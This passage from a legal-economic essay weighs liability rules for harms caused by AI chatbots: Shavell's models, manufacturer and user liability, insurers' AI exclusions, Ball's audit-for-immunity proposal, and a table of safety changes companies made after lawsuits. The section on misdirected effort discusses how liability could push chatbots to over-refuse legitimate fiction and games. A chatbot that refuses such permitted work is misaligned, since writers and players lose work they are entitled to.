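| Negligence with shared fault | $6m | $7m |

Making users bear the loss now prevents no harm. Under shared fault, the developer still builds the check as long as it expects juries to give it more than 30% of the fault when both sides are careless, because the check costs $3 million, or 30% of $10 million. Shared fault and full developer liability now both lead to a total of $7 million. Under either rule, the developer spends $3 million on the check. Under full developer liability it also pays injured users $4 million, while under shared fault the users bear that $4 million themselves.

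The rules also affect how much people use the product, a separate effect that Shavell (1980) analyzed in *Strict Liability versus Negligence*. A developer has to cover the cost of injuries in its price under strict liability, but a careful developer can leave that cost out under negligence. If the chatbot has 500,000 users, the $4 million of remaining harm comes to $8 a year for each of them, and users who see a quarter of the risk count only $2. Under negligence, some will therefore subscribe even though the product is worth less to them than its full cost. The effect is harder to predict for a free chatbot, because its developer might respond to liability with more advertising or tighter limits instead of a higher price.

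No liability rule based only on care can get both sides to take the right precautions and also use the product the right amount. As Shavell explains, each side would have to bear the whole loss, but compensation moves it from one to the other. In theory, the developer could pay the state for the harm while users bear their own losses, but injured families would then receive no compensation. The civil penalties that state attorneys general want from OpenAI work somewhat like this.

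When users underestimate a risk, it is also harder to argue that they chose to bear it by accepting the terms of use. People who think a danger is tiny will not pay extra for a product whose maker accepts liability for it, so competing companies may offer terms that leave users worse off. Owen's click to accept the terms is therefore poor evidence that he weighed the danger and accepted it in return for a lower price.

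### What the example assumes

Shavell's 1980 comparison assumes that people do not mind risk for its own sake, that running the legal system costs nothing, and that it does not matter who gains and who loses. The worked example also assumes that courts measure care and harm correctly, that everyone can pay the damages they owe, and that money can fully compensate for an injury.

People try to stay alive whether or not anyone would compensate their families, so full developer liability would not make users indifferent to danger. If users judged the risk correctly, the total under that rule would probably be closer to $6 million than $7 million. But damages for a death mainly compensate survivors for their own losses, which may be far less than the life was worth to the person who died. If a developer expects damages to be too low, it will spend too little on preventing deaths.

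Legal costs could change the ranking of the rules. Older estimates cited by Shavell put them at a dollar or more for every dollar a victim receives. If injured users received $4 million under full developer liability, legal costs would bring the total to at least $11 million, which is worse than leaving users with the loss. In theory, nobody would sue under negligence because everybody would be careful. In practice people do sue, often because they cannot tell whether the company was careful, and a negligence case usually costs more to decide. The gap in legal costs between the two rules is therefore smaller than in theory, but it is still a serious argument against strict liability. A compensation fund might cost less to run than either. Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, cites an estimate that the federal scheme for vaccine injuries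 delivers 85% of its money to victims, compared with about half in ordinary injury suits.

### When users cannot pay for the harm they do

The calculation changes when the injured person is someone other than the user, such as the night watchman. *Manufacturer Liability for Harms Caused by Consumers to Others* (Hay and Spier, 2005) finds that users alone should be liable if they can pay for the harm in full. A user who would have to pay the watchman $4 million has good reason to take care, to prefer a safer chatbot and to use it less. The company will then make the chatbot safer because its customers want that.

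Users who cannot pay for the harm they cause have much less reason to do any of this, so they take too few precautions and prefer a cheap product to a safe one. In these cases, Hay and Spier recommend that the user pay as much as possible and the manufacturer pay the rest. If Owen owed the watchman $4 million and had $200,000, the company would owe $3.8 million. Owen would still be less careful than he should be, because he could lose only $200,000, but the company would have reason to consider the whole loss when designing its product. Hay and Spier apply the same reasoning to deliberate harm, including crimes.

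Their rule can backfire when customers differ. In their example, scaled to 100 customers, a product costs $10 to make. Ninety-nine customers are harmless and value it at $12.99 each. The other values it at $310.01 but will cause $300 of harm and can't pay for that harm. If only users are liable, the product sells for $10, everyone buys it, and the total benefit minus the harm is about $296. If the manufacturer has to cover the harm, the average cost of $3 per customer raises the price to $13. The harmless customers then stop buying, the price for the remaining customer rises to $310, and the total benefit minus the harm falls to one cent.

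This happens when dangerous customers are least willing to give up the product. That may be true of chatbots, since the people most attached to a character could be both the most at risk and the last to cancel. But Hay and Spier assume that manufacturers cannot tell customers apart or control how they use the product after the sale. The company behind a hosted chatbot receives every message and can interrupt one conversation without raising anybody else's price, so the case for its liability is stronger than it would be for a gun manufacturer. Hay and Spier's assumption does hold for a model that people download and run themselves.

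Hay and Spier also find that the rule can lead customers who could pay damages to buy products that are safer than is worthwhile, and that user-only liability is better when enough customers can pay. Hardly anyone can pay $4 million, so this objection is weak for serious injuries.

### Insurers' AI exclusions

A company may also be unable to pay. The small games company with a spy app would probably need insurance to compensate even one paralysed user. Shavell explains that an insurer that can observe companies' precautions can charge the careful ones less, so insurance does not have to make companies careless. However, many insurers are preparing to stop covering this risk.

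Since January 2026, insurers have been able to use standard wording from ISO, a subsidiary of the insurance data company Verisk, to exclude injuries "arising out of generative artificial intelligence" from a business's general liability policy. *Insurer Interest in AI Coverage Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (Jergler, 2026) describes three versions, two of which exclude bodily injury. By April, Chubb, Travelers, AIG, Berkshire Hathaway and W.R. Berkley had filed to use this wording or their own equivalents, according to *ISO's generative AI exclusion is already on thousands of CGL policies* (Rosanes, 2026). A review of state filings found 2,369 records of such exclusions in 49 states by the middle of the year. The count covers filings rather than policies in force, so it does not show how many businesses have lost cover. But *The AI clause that may already be on your contractor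 client's policy* (Rosanes, 2026) reports that no state-licensed ("admitted") insurer was selling a product to replace the lost cover.

If the games company's policy had this exclusion, Owen might recover nothing from it and would have to sue the model's developer. A large developer could pay for his injury without insurance. Even it could not cover some losses, but these are much larger than roleplay injuries. Sellers (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big*, reports Anthropic's warning that a catastrophic incident could exceed what insurers can cover. Zeballos-Roig (2026), in *Anthropic warns its insurance may not cover a 'catastrophic AI-related incident'*, quotes Anthropic's statement in the same filing that its current policy may not provide "sufficient coverage".

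In *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, Allen (2026) calls on the government to help build a market for AI insurance. Such a market could also improve safety if insurers covered the games company only when its app had a tested way to leave the story.

### How liability can misdirect effort

The worked example gives each side one useful precaution, so it cannot show a developer choosing the wrong one, which is what critics of liability mostly worry about.

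Strict liability can lead developers to make chatbots refuse too much. Suppose a filter costs the developer nothing, prevents $2 million of injuries and ruins novels and games worth $8 million. A developer that pays for every injury will install it unless enough users leave, because nobody sues when a chatbot refuses to write a murder scene. John McGinnis, a law professor quoted in JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide*, argues that strict liability could discourage AI systems that are "on net, vastly beneficial". Negligence can also cause over-refusal. Shavell shows that when courts sometimes misjudge how careful a company was, companies tend to take more care than the law requires, as a safety margin. The harm is limited because novelists can switch to a competitor and a jury applying Hand's test can count what they would lose.

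Holding developers liable for missing warnings encourages them to add disclaimers, which cost almost nothing. A disclaimer may help a developer in court even if it doesn't change anyone's behaviour, just as the AI labels in the experiments didn't.

Companies might also monitor less, because knowing about a dangerous user can create a duty to act, as it would under Lior's *Tarasoff* proposal. This is mainly a problem with negligence, since under strict liability a company pays whether or not it knew and so gains little from ignorance. Strict liability also rewards precautions that a court cannot see. A jury can easily find out whether an app had a crisis filter, but not how carefully a reviewer read a flagged conversation.

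The last complaint is that verdicts are unpredictable. Ball writes that courts have awarded very different sums for similar harms, and that lawyers have reason to sue the richest company instead of the most culpable one. He adds that uncertainty about liability caused a panic among insurers in the 1980s, when vaccine makers and day-care providers struggled to get insurance. The worry about rich defendants may be exaggerated, because Nguyen and colleagues cite research by Hans that found no support for the simple idea that juries make companies pay because they have money. The jurors did hold companies to a higher standard than individuals, but they were also more suspicious of the injured people.

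Even a perfectly predictable rule can fail to encourage spending on safety. If a chatbot caused 40% of a certain kind of death, and no evidence could identify which ones, its developer would escape liability every time under the usual standard of proof and would have no financial reason to prevent any of them. Shavell describes an alternative in which the developer pays 40% of the loss in every case.

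### Evidence from medical implants

In *When Does Product Liability Risk Chill Innovation?* (2022), Alberto Galasso and Hong Luo found a case in which liability did discourage innovation. A small company called Vitek sold jaw implants containing DuPont's Teflon. The implants failed, Vitek went bankrupt in 1990, and patients sued DuPont, which had supplied a few cents' worth of material for each implant. DuPont won most of the suits, but it and other suppliers stopped selling materials for permanent implants. Galasso and Luo found that implant patents fell by roughly a third compared with patents for other medical devices. In 1998 Congress protected suppliers of implant materials from most such suits.

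In the spy app case, the games company is in Vitek's position and the developer is in DuPont's, so Goldman's fear that developers would stop licensing their models has a precedent. But DuPont earned almost nothing from implants and could not see how surgeons used them, whereas AI developers earn a lot from licensing and can observe how a hosted model behaves. Patent counts also do not show whether the lost implants would have been safe.

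An earlier paper by Galasso and Luo, *Tort Reform and Innovation* (2017), suggests that liability can also encourage innovation. When states limited the liability of doctors and hospitals, medical device patents fell, presumably because doctors had less reason to buy safer equipment. Liability seems most likely to discourage innovation when it falls on a supplier that has little to gain from the sale.

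### Immunity in exchange for oversight

Dean Ball, a policy researcher, wants to replace some of this liability with inspection. Under his proposal, a government commission would license private bodies to set safety standards for AI developers. A developer could choose to join one of these bodies, which would audit it every year. In return, nobody could sue a certified developer for harm caused by other people's misuse of its models. The developer would lose this protection if it failed to comply, or if it had been reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent.

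Developers might all pick the most lenient body. Ball answers that the commission could close down a body that ignored violations, which would remove the protection from every company that body had certified. That would be a strong deterrent if the commission were willing to use it, but it might well hesitate to expose half the industry to lawsuits because of one bad auditor.

Ball compares AI to telephones and electricity. A fraud victim cannot sue the phone company just because the swindler used a phone, and he thinks making AI developers pay for every misuse of intelligence would be like making them pay for the harms of civilisation. The comparison works fairly well for a model that helps a criminal write a polite email. It works badly for roleplay, because a chatbot writes its own words, while a phone company only carries the caller's. Liability also does not cover every misuse, since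 the injured person must still prove causation and either a defect or carelessness.

The effect on safety spending would depend on the auditors. If they required the $3 million check, the worked example would give the same totals as negligence with shared fault, and developers would know the standard in advance. If they did not, the totals would be the same as when users bear everything. The watchman would do worse in either case, because he could no longer sue a certified company for ordinary carelessness and Owen could not pay him. Owen might keep his own claim, because playing a spy story is not really misuse and Ball is mainly concerned with harm to third parties.

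Ball also suggests milder versions. Protection could end above a certain number of deaths or $500 million of property damage, or courts could presume that a certified developer had taken reasonable care unless the injured person proved otherwise. The presumption seems the better compromise, because it would reward certification and still leave the watchman a claim.

The RISE Act, introduced in June 2025 by US Senator Cynthia Lummis, a Wyoming Republican, is narrower. It would protect developers from liability when professionals such as doctors or lawyers use AI to serve clients. To qualify, a developer would have to publish information about the model's design, instructions and known limits, and the protection would not cover recklessness or deliberate misconduct. Hay and Spier's analysis gives this some support, since professionals often carry insurance and can judge a model's answers better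 than most people. One objection is that publishing a model's weaknesses does not fix them, and small clinics cannot test the model themselves. The bill would not affect Owen's claim, because no professional was involved. It has the same January 2027 deadline as the AI LEAD Act.

### What companies changed after they were sued

Several companies changed their chatbots soon after lawsuits, but usually while others were pressing them too.

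| Date | Change | Pressure at the time |
|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | Character.AI announces crisis pop-ups and changes for minors | Megan Garcia sues the same day |
| December 2024 | Character.AI announces a separate model for teenagers and plans for parental controls | Two families sue in Texas; the state's attorney general opens an investigation |
| September 2025 | OpenAI introduces parental controls and begins routing signs of distress to models that reason for longer | The Raines sued in August; the Federal Trade Commission questions seven chatbot companies |
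| November 2025 | Character.AI ends open-ended chat for under-18s | More families have sued; California has passed its companion chatbot law; senators propose banning AI companions for minors |
| January 2026 | Meta suspends teenagers' access to its AI characters | Reuters has exposed its rules on chats with children; a child-safety trial in New Mexico is about to begin |
| February 2026 | OpenAI promises to report more threats to the police | Canadian ministers demand answers about Tumbler Ridge |
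| Spring 2026 | Google updates Gemini's crisis referrals | Joel Gavalas has sued; other chatbot suits are mounting |

The first row is the best evidence that liability worked, because the change came on the day of the lawsuit. But Character.AI must have prepared the features earlier, and it knew that journalists were about to report Sewell's death. By autumn 2025, nobody can tell from the dates whether a company was responding to families, regulators or the press. OpenAI made its promise about the police before the Tumbler Ridge families sued, although it could easily have expected them to.

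These pressures also strengthen one another. Garcia and Adam Raine's father both testified to a Senate committee in September 2025, and reporters and legislators got much of their information from the two lawsuits. Lawsuits may therefore have improved safety through publicity, without any court ordering a company to pay. A fair test would compare similar companies that faced the same press and regulators but different risks of being sued. That is difficult when a few companies sell nearly the same product in every state.

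The lawsuits may also help explain OpenAI's support for Adam's Law, since a company facing dozens of them may well prefer a written standard to one juries set later. But OpenAI's safeguards have not solved the problem. GPT-5.5, which it released after introducing most of them, still rarely responded properly to scattered warning signs in Peart and colleagues' tests.
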